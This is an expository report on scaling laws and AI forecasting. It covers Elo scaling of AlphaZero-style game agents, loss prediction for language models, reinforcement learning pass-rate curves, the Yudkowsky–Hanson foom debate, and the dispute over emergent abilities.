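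Neumann and Gros trained each network size six times, and the trend held for average agents as well as for the best ones. When they gave every agent ample training, strength also followed a power law in the number of network parameters, with an exponent of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. In Connect Four, agents deviated from the power law only when they were within ten Elo points of a perfect player.

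The agents' prediction error was a much worse guide to how well they played, and someone who watched it alone would have missed most of their improvement. On Connect Four positions labelled by a perfect solver, the error in predicting the winner hardly changed with network size, and the error in predicting the best moves fell only slightly.

### From a 10% to a 90% score

Suppose a program scores 10% against an opponent whose strength never changes. To score 90%, it has to climb from 382 points below the opponent to 382 points above:

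2 × 400·log10 9 ≈ 763 Elo points

Its strength has to grow 81-fold. The computing power this takes depends on the exponent. The last column assumes that the computing power of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, as in the earlier loss-curve example.

| Slope from | Elo points per tenfold | Computing power needed | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 34 times | 2.2 years |
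| Independent attempts | 400 | 81 times | 2.7 years |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | about 3,000 times | 5.0 years |

The time is much shorter inside one run, because the developer already has the hardware. An agent that followed the Hex frontier on fixed hardware and scored 10% after one hour would score 90% after 34 hours. With the Connect Four exponent, reaching 90% would take about four months.

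A single run can also climb more steeply than the frontier, because it starts below the frontier and has to rise faster to reach it. In just under three hours on one graphics card, Jones's fastest 9×9 agent gained almost 2,000 points, more than two and a half times the 763 in the example.

AlphaGo Zero also improved faster than the frontier slopes suggest. Its rating matched AlphaGo Lee's after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A player who wins 100 games in a row very probably has an expected score of at least 97%, which means a lead of at least 600 rating points. Doubling the training time doubles the computation, which would add only 150 points at Jones's slope. The comparison is rough because AlphaGo Zero had 0.4 seconds per move when its rating passed AlphaGo Lee's, but two hours per game in the match.

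Under the same power law, outsiders can therefore have years of warning or only hours. They have years if developers increase their computing power gradually and publish results along the way. But a developer that has been using a small part of its computing power can use 34 times as much in the next run, and outsiders would then see the whole rise in rating as one step.

### Where scaling fails

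Larger networks do not always play better. In Oware, a game in which players move seeds between pits and capture them, Neumann and Gros found a compute exponent of only 0.37, at which raising the win rate from 10% to 90% would take about 144,000 times as much computing power. The largest networks also ended up weaker than medium-sized ones. Limited capacity cannot explain this, since a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can.

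Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found the same reversal in checkers. To look for its cause, they first examined why scaling is normally smooth. Under Zipf's law, the second most common item appears about half as often as the first, the third about a third as often, and so on. Positions in AlphaZero's games follow this pattern closely. The agents also had the lowest error on the most frequent positions, even though these come early in the game and are the hardest to evaluate by search. If a network learns common positions first and larger networks also learn rarer ones, steady growth in size brings steady improvement.

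Oware and checkers do not follow this order. Both games remove pieces until few are left. Many different games therefore end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data. In Oware, the larger networks predicted endings better and openings worse. The largest one learned the openings, then partly forgot them. Openings matter more, because even an unguided search can usually find the right move on a nearly empty board.

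This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The anomaly is harder to see in checkers, and removing late positions from the Oware training data did not solve the problem. In their earlier paper, Neumann and Gros suspected that the network's input format for Oware positions caused the problem. They had seen the same failure in another simple game, and it disappeared when they restored AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network must beat the old one before replacing it.

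Anyone who extrapolated from the small Oware networks would have overestimated the strength of the large ones and prepared too early. But Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so a forecaster who took the downturn as permanent would have been surprised by the next adjustment to the settings.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

All these curves give each player a single number, which works only if differences in strength add up. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Under the Elo formula, the first two results imply that A beats C only about 57% of the time, so no three ratings can fit all three results. In rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one other and loses to the third, ratings carry no information. *On the Limitations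 of Elo* (2022) describes chess, shogi and Go as mostly free of such cycles, and the video game StarCraft II as full of them. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites violations among Go programs and in human chess.

Ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents varied significantly when other agents joined or left, and treats comparisons between papers as unreliable. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol when calculating ratings because ratings based on self-play alone were unrealistically high. Without games against humans, a self-play curve can show steady improvement but not where human level is.

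The straight lines in Hex and Connect Four hold up well against these objections. Jones rated all his agents again using only games against one top agent, which removes any problem with cycles. The curves were noisier but had the same form, with a slope of 600 points instead of 500. Neumann and Gros rated their Connect Four agents against a perfect solver weakened to different degrees, and got almost the same exponent for network size. The form of the frontier is therefore better established than its slope, but the slope determines how much warning time there is.

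Even the moment when a program passes the best human can depend on an arbitrary setting. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program played 1,147 games of an online strategy game with thousands of rated players. Its rating came from a formula with a constant, K, that sets how far each result moves a rating. The lower bound on the program's lead over every other player was 66 points with K at 10, −7 with K at 20, and −102 with K at 40. The first figure supports calling the program superhuman, while the other two leave the question open. The first may be the fairest, because a low K suits players with long records.

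Draws reduce rating differences near the top of the scale. AlphaZero beat Stockfish without losing any of 100 games, but 72 were draws, so its score of 64% corresponds to a rating lead of only 100 points. In shogi, where draws are rare, it lost eight games to Elmo and still led by about 400 points. A program's chess rating curve can therefore flatten while the program is becoming almost impossible to beat.

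Perfect play sets a ceiling on ratings in Hex and Connect Four, but nobody knows how far above human players the ceiling is in chess or Go. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests that chess engines, which can already beat any human, may be able to keep improving over many more orders of magnitude of computing power. A ceiling far above human level does not delay when systems surpass human players.

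Researchers have begun to use Elo outside two-player games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compares agents on single-player tasks as if they were playing each other, and fits a straight line between Elo and the logarithm of training compute. It uses Elo because the best average reward per attempt need not rise smoothly with compute. Some of the smoothness of rating curves may therefore come from the choice of scale.

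### What Yudkowsky and Hanson inferred

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one could. He argued that its simple design had beaten more complicated ones, that it played better for discarding centuries of human Go knowledge, and that one laboratory was far ahead of everyone else. Go programs had also gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI improving its own design. He admitted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

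Hanson replied that he had never doubted that AI could advance quickly in narrow fields. Computer science already had simple, general tools that beat humans at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero was another. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways. He thought that whether one system could outgrow the world depended on progress across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy, and that a Go program provided little evidence about such broad progress.

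On speed and design, the results favour Yudkowsky. The ratings in the table above rose by about 2,000 points in two years. When Silver and colleagues trained different network designs on the same games, switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. At Jones's slope, gaining 1,200 points without design changes would take about 250 times as much computing power, though nobody has shown that this slope applies to Go. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that evidence of big, lumpy innovations that greatly improve a system could change his view. These two simple design changes look like examples, though only within one game.

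Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge is weaker than it sounds, because AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go even though it needed no human games. The rules let it simulate the result of any move and score every finished game without error. A program learning medicine or business has no such simulator. DeepMind's lead also shrank. By 2021 Jones, working with rented graphics cards, could draw on several open-source versions of AlphaZero, although his boards were much smaller than a Go board.

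It is harder to judge how broadly the method applies, because AlphaGo Zero's curve measures only its strength at Go. AlphaZero soon learned chess, shogi and Go with almost the same settings, so the method was not specific to Go. But each game needed its own network and training run, which fits Hanson's picture of a tool that people apply to one task at a time.

Language models are better evidence on this point, because one model can do many kinds of work. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, in which a simple design and a lot of computing power beat many specialised programs. That counts against Hanson's view that broad ability requires a complicated combination of tools. But it does not show that one project would outgrow all the others, since competitors can also buy computing power and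 copy a simple design.

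## How far ahead do scaling laws predict training results?

Developers have used scaling laws to predict the final loss of very large language model training runs from runs with 300 to 10,000 times less computing power. These predictions can fail if the training recipe changes or if the curve bends sharply beyond the range of the small runs. For reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, tests have confirmed predictions only up to two to three times the computing power covered by the data.

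### Fitting the curve

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The higher the probability it gives to the correct token, the lower its loss. Loss is usually measured in nats. At a loss of 2 nats, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 14% on average (using the geometric mean).

To make a scaling law, researchers train many small models with different numbers of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), N, on different numbers of tokens, D. They fit a formula to the final losses and then insert the size of the model they plan to train. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, introduced the standard formula:

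L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which exists because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited model size and limited training data. Hoffmann's team at DeepMind trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes these values.

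DeepMind's largest model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. According to the formula, Gopher's limited size added only 0.05 nats to its loss, while its limited data added 0.25. A smaller model trained on more data should therefore do better with the same computing power. DeepMind trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

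Training takes about 6·N·D calculations, so a fixed amount of computing power C forces a choice between a larger model and more data. At the best choice, N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), which makes both terms shrink at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the resulting power law:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With Hoffmann's values, the exponent is about 0.15.

Leaving out E, the floor on loss, makes forecasts too optimistic about how soon progress will come. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without this floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a model with 12 billion parameters.

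### Three generations of exponents

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of processor time to measure how error falls with more training data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They found that error follows a power law with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. Better network designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The paper also describes a flat region before the power law, where a model has so little data that it can only guess, and another after it, where error levels off at an irreducible minimum.

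In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power law in model size, data and computing power. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. They saw no flattening at the upper end, although they noted that the loss must level off eventually.

| Source | What doubles | Exponent | Effect |
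|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues (translation) | Data | 0.128 | Error falls 8% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters | 0.076 | Loss falls 5% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Data | 0.095 | Loss falls 6% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Computing power | 0.050 | Loss falls 3% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Parameters | 0.34 | Size term falls 21% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Data | 0.28 | Data term falls 18% |
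| Hoffmann and colleagues | Computing power | 0.15 | Reducible loss falls 10% |

The two exponents for computing power differ mainly because Kaplan's team fitted the loss without subtracting a floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that nearly all such fits give an exponent of about 0.05.

The two teams also disagreed about how to use additional computing power. For a tenfold increase, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. Meanwhile, developers had built larger and larger models and trained most of them on about 300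 billion tokens. A straight line had fit the results of one way of training very well across seven orders of magnitude, even though a better way was available with the same computing power.

### Predictions made before large runs

The best-known prediction is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and fitted their losses with the formula L = a·C^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the computing power and c is the irreducible loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate on the published chart, though OpenAI gave no numerical error. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on some programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the computing power.

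Marin, an open project, trained a family of models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the largest run's final loss before starting that run. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the page for one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. The largest run used 10^23 calculations, about 300 times as many as the largest run used to fit the scaling law.

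*Meta Models* (2026) compared several methods on Delphi, using 81 small runs to predict seven larger ones. The Marin team's own forecasts were off by 0.018 nats on average, and a standard Chinchilla-style fit by 0.149. The newest method, which uses a general-purpose prediction model to correct the Chinchilla fit, was off by 0.009. A scaling law's accuracy therefore depends heavily on how people fit it, even with the same data.

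The approach also works outside language modeling. *Predict before you train* (2026) used a scaling law to predict the losses of five particle-physics models, the largest of which was trained with over 100 times the computing power of any run used to fit the law.

Scaling laws become less reliable the further they are extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula described Hoffmann's runs well when fitted to all of them, but predicted held-out runs worse as the gap in computing power between them and the fitted runs grew. Published error bars may understate this risk, because standard confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the fitted range, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in simulations in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that changing the data or the training procedure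 can change the curve itself. Forecasts also depend on the run going smoothly. When Marin scaled up an earlier recipe to 32 billion parameters, the loss became unstable between about 70,000 and 80,000 steps, and the team had to intervene.

### Slow in computing power, steady in time

With an exponent of 0.15, halving the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much computing power. A developer that started with one unit of computing power and added one more each year would need 90 years. If computing power instead grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss falls by 22% a year and halves in 2.8 years. Exponential growth in spending thus makes progress steady. The earlier loss-curve example gave a halving time of 8.6 years because it used an exponent of 0.05, which suits the whole loss better than the reducible part.

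If training compute grows fivefold a year, reducible loss falls by a steady percentage, so each year's absolute reduction is smaller than the last. On Hoffmann's curve, an optimally sized model trained with Chinchilla's compute has about 0.24 nats of reducible loss. The first year of growth would remove 0.05 nats and the second would remove 0.04.

The predictions are so accurate partly because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. Ten thousand times as much computing power only cuts the reducible loss to about a quarter, so GPT-4's loss was much closer to the small models' losses than its computing power was to theirs. But a small error in loss can correspond to a large error in time. On Hoffmann's curve at 10^23 calculations, Marin's average error of 0.018 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in computing power, or three months of growth at fivefold per year. The Chinchilla-style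 fit's error of 0.149 nats corresponds to a factor of between 12 and 64, or 1.6 to 2.6 years, depending on whether the predicted loss was too high or too low. These conversions are rough because the two projects measured loss on different text.

### Breaks in the trend

Some curves follow one power law for a while and then switch to another. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, describe such curves with a chain of power laws joined by breaks:

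y = a + b·x^(−c0) · Π (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as data or computing power, and a is the limit. The symbol Π means multiplying together one factor for each break. Break i occurs at x = d_i and changes the slope by c_i, and a smaller f_i makes the break sharper. With enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit proves little. Caballero's team therefore tested it on larger runs left out of the fit. Its predictions were the best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no rival formula was best on more than 14% of either.

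Simpler formulas can do better over short extrapolations. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times more computing power. A simple power law had a slightly smaller error than a broken power law, and both were within three percentage points on average.

Sharper breaks are harder to see coming. Suppose a break changes the slope by 1 and the largest run so far is a tenth of the scale at which the break occurs. If f is 1 (a gradual break), the part of the curve above its limit is already 9% below the old power law, which careful measurements could detect. If f is 0.1 (a sharper break), the difference is one part in a hundred billion, too small for any real experiment to detect.

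Caballero's team found this problem in small networks learning to add four-digit numbers. The curve became much steeper at about 415 training examples, but the team could predict the rest of it only by including results from networks trained on at least 720, even though they had averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each data size. In a simulation without noise, they still needed data from 415 examples, almost exactly where the curve breaks. If the quantity on the horizontal axis grew fivefold a year, it would take about four months to go from 415 to 720, so observers would recognise the new trend about four months after it began.

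Before a sharp break, a developer can know the current slope and how well it has predicted past runs, but cannot tell from the curve alone whether a break lies ahead, where it is, or whether it will speed up progress or slow it down. Runs at a larger scale help, unlike more runs at the same scale, so Caballero's team expects organisations with more computing power to have more foresight.

### Reinforcement learning

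After pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, most language models go through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to use approaches that succeeded. Researchers usually measure progress in this stage by the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which cannot exceed 100%.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours to study how the pass rate grows. They fitted a sigmoid in computing power:

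R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness. (A and B have different meanings in the loss formula.) The pass-rate formula is a logistic curve with the logarithm of computing power in place of time. If computing power grows by a constant factor g each year, the pass rate follows an S-curve over time with growth rate k = B·ln g.

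Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much computing power, where B measures how steep the curve is. When Khatri's team trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics with its best recipe, B was about 2, so this took about nine times as much computing power. According to the team, OpenAI increased its computing power for reinforcement learning more than tenfold between two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. At that pace, most of the gain from one recipe could come within a single generation of models, and outsiders might see only the start and end of the curve.

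The team tested the formula by extending its runs. It fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of one run, leaving out the unstable beginning, and the prediction closely matched the results up to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 hours predicted the results up to 45,000. Both predictions were checked against held-out data, but they extrapolated by factors of only 2 and 2.8, compared with up to 10,000 for predictions of pretraining loss.

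Two follow-ups show that the ceiling is hard to find. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a sigmoid, which levels off, and a straight line against the logarithm of computing power, which doesn't, both fitted the data almost perfectly. Predictions for up to twice the computing power were reliable in mathematics but less so in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) concludes that determining the ceiling reliably requires a run long enough to reach it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also describes long, log-linear improvement from reinforcement learning.

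The formula shows why both a straight line and a sigmoid fit. When B is 2, a straight line through the sigmoid's midpoint predicts 85% of the total gain at twice the midpoint's computing power, while the sigmoid predicts 80%, a difference that noise can easily hide. At four times the computing power, the line predicts an impossible 119% and the sigmoid 94%. Tests that only double the computing power therefore provide little evidence about whether a plateau is near.

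*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also found that models with lower pretraining loss reached higher pass rates after the same amount of reinforcement learning. A developer that can predict pretraining loss therefore has some advance information about the results of reinforcement learning.

### A ceiling that moves

Khatri's ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one method. When the team used higher numerical precision in the network's final layer, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the best recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who used the first curve to forecast that the pass rate would never reach 0.55 would have been wrong once the precision changed. The same change made little difference to this model once the team had adopted its other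 improvements, so the ceiling depends on the whole recipe.

Other changes raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Models that could reason for up to 32,000 tokens started out behind those limited to 14,000, then overtook them. A larger model outperformed the eight-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. A fitted ceiling is good evidence that more of the same training will soon stop helping, but weak evidence for a general plateau in AI, because developers who see a curve flatten have good reason to change the training recipe.

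### What developers know before a run

A developer can estimate the final loss of a large run before training begins, because it has the results of its small runs and knows the training recipe and how much computing power it plans to use. It still has to work out which abilities will come with that loss.

Outsiders usually lack most of this information. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data, training method and computing power, and its chart shows computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Researchers have tried to recover data from published charts. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* used software to find the circles on OpenAI's chart and fit a curve to them. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) used 133 training runs that another group read off the graphics in Meta's Llama 3 report.

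Outsiders who know how much computing power was used to train a model can estimate what it might achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the benchmark scores that developers can reach with further training after a given amount of pretraining, with a calibration error of about 2% on new data. But such estimates can be far too low if a developer has privately improved its training recipe. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the coding-model company Magic reports that it matched the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro Base with about a fiftieth of the computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that saving equals almost two and a half years of growth.

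Developers could narrow this gap by publishing their forecasts before training ends. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions of various abilities before large training runs, and hoped that others would do the same. But it published its forecast of GPT-4's loss only in its report on the finished model, which was too late to warn the public.

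## Why can an ability appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly?

Training loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so it can fall smoothly while a model goes from always failing at a particular task to usually succeeding. Sometimes the jump comes from the scoring, because a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers hides steady improvement. In other cases the network learns something abruptly. In tests on existing models, researchers have predicted when stronger models would gain an ability by using weaker models that lacked it, but only about two to four times ahead in computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that gives five to eleven months of warning.

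### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One example is a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply above chance at 2·10^22 calculations (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 10^23 calculations (68 billion parameters). A forecast based on GPT-3's threshold would have put LaMDA's jump at a fifth of the training compute it needed, which is about a year too early if compute grows fivefold a year.

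A flat curve can also mislead people about what a model lacks. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, scored above chance after being trained with about eight times as much computing power.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can produce such jumps. Suppose a task needs s correct steps in a row, and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

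success rate = p^s

| Accuracy per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

If the error per step starts at 20% and halves every year, success on the 50-step task rises from 0.001% to 0.5%, 8%, 28% and then 53% in successive years. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would notice almost nothing for the first year and a steep rise after the second, while someone who counted errors per step would see a steady halving throughout. The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which isn't strictly true, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and a system that can catch its own mistakes would do better than these figures suggest.

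Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on four- and five-digit answers jumped when they required the whole answer to be right, but improved smoothly when they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting. Some scores of zero also came from short tests. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has about a 60% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, but less than a 1% chance on 1,000. With more questions, every GPT-3 model scored above chance.

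They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that was the source of many claimed cases. Over 92% of these cases used one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They could also make image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh metric. This is strong evidence that scoring can create jumps, although the arithmetic experiment compared only four model sizes.

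The formula explains where a rise begins better than it explains how steep the rise is. Suppose the loss per step, −ln p, is a power law in computing power F with exponent b. Then

success rate = exp(−s·a·F^(−b))

where a is a constant. Going from 10% to 90% success requires the loss per step to fall about 22-fold, however many steps the task has. A longer task moves the rise to a higher level of computing power without making it any steeper on a logarithmic axis. With b at 1, the rise takes 22 times as much computing power, or about two years at fivefold growth. With b at 0.15, the exponent for the reducible loss on ordinary text, it would take almost 13 years. So if an ability goes from rare to reliable within one generation of models, the errors on that task were probably falling much faster than the average loss.

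Wei answered in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that people want complete success from many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is of little use to them. Similarly, a program has to run and a safe has to open. Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues had found that the loss on six emergent tasks improved while the scores stayed flat, but they still could not tell when the scores would rise.

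As Wei says, users see the ability appear suddenly, but Schaeffer's team is right that a developer can often see improvement earlier. How much warning the developer gets depends on knowing how many steps the task has. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 50-step task 61% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

### Jumps that a smoother metric does not remove

Schaeffer and colleagues made jumps in LaMDA's scores disappear by switching to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the same score to MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The Anthropic researcher Alex Tamkin similarly said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly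 Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some jumps remain even with continuous metrics or one-step predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook-style overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

The most extreme jumps come from tiny networks. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small network on half of a division table in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, and tested it on the other half. The network got almost all of the training half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of learning on the unseen half until 100,000 steps, and approached perfect accuracy there only near a million. The team called this late jump "grokking".

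A continuous metric would have misled an observer here, because the loss on the unseen half rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it began to fall, as if the network were getting worse. However, Power's team chose settings that emphasised the delay. Long delays were typical only when the network had barely enough data to find the rule. With more data, performance on the two halves improved together.

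The change inside the network is gradual. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that networks of this kind do modular addition by turning it into rotation around a circle. This let them measure how much of the mechanism existed at each point in training. The network first memorised the training examples, then built the general mechanism while its test score stayed flat, and finally removed the memorised answers.

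Such a measure could give warning during the flat period, but researchers usually need to study the finished mechanism before they can build it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the normal procedure as analysing the network at the end of training and then applying the measure to earlier snapshots. This works for an ability that researchers already understand from another model, but it helps much less with a new one. Grokking experiments also differ from pretraining, which has no small set of labelled examples to memorise. To study delayed learning in pretraining, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares grammar questions whose phrases occurred in the training text with questions whose phrases did not.

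Ordinary language models go through at least one abrupt change that is large enough to show in the loss. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow again. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely the next time "Ada" appears.

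To measure how well models use earlier text, Olsson's team compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The gap was under 0.15 nats until models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed over the same period, and the training loss had a visible bump. Because the measure is a difference between two losses, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

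The evidence linking this ability to induction heads is strongest in small models. Removing the heads from the simplest models took away almost all of the ability. Models with a single layer normally don't develop it, but they did when the team changed their design to let induction heads form. For large models, the team had only correlations, from as few as 15 snapshots per run. A later controlled study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), also found that loss dropped suddenly when these heads formed.

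Most abilities affect too little of ordinary text to noticeably change the average loss. Suppose a model suddenly learns a skill that lowers its loss by 2 nats on one token in 10,000. Its average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats. Even Marin's very good forecasts of its final losses missed by 0.018 nats on average, which is 90 times as much. A model could therefore gain many such skills without visibly changing its loss curve, and a smooth curve may be the sum of many small jumps at different times.

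### Jumps in training and jumps across sizes

Grokking and the formation of induction heads happen within a single training run, so a developer watching closely might get hours or days of notice. GPT-3's jump in arithmetic appears between finished models of different sizes, so the notice could last until someone trains the next larger model.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia, a set of open language models with published training snapshots, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs with different random starting values. In one task, all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to continue a repeated sequence, while some runs at smaller sizes never did.

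In the runs that succeeded, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive snapshots, at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing of the jump varied randomly between runs, but it came earlier on average in larger models. The jump coincided with the network learning which earlier tokens to attend to. When the team copied these attention patterns from the snapshot after the jump into the one before it, the earlier snapshot gained most of the ability.

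This suggests how a jump during training becomes a jump across model sizes. If every run stops after the same number of steps, the larger model has usually learned the skill by then and the smaller one often has not. Chance also matters. If three in ten runs at a given size learn a skill, a developer who trains only one model will see either complete success or complete failure. The average over many runs rises more gradually with size, but few developers could afford to train their largest model ten times. The tasks were simple and the models small by current standards, so more complex abilities may not follow the same pattern.

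### Predicting abilities in advance

Finer-grained metrics are the simplest way to get advance warning. Schaeffer and colleagues used them to rescore answers from existing models, which produced smoother curves but not a forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist quoted by Quanta Magazine, objected that their paper does not explain how to predict when a metric will show an abrupt improvement. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's programming results from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but those smaller models could already solve some of the problems.

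*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) takes another approach, pooling benchmark scores from 77 public models in 21 families. A family is a series of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Three combinations of these scores captured about 97% of the variation. Within a family, the main combination rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ruan's team then modelled success on a harder task as a logistic function of the three combinations.

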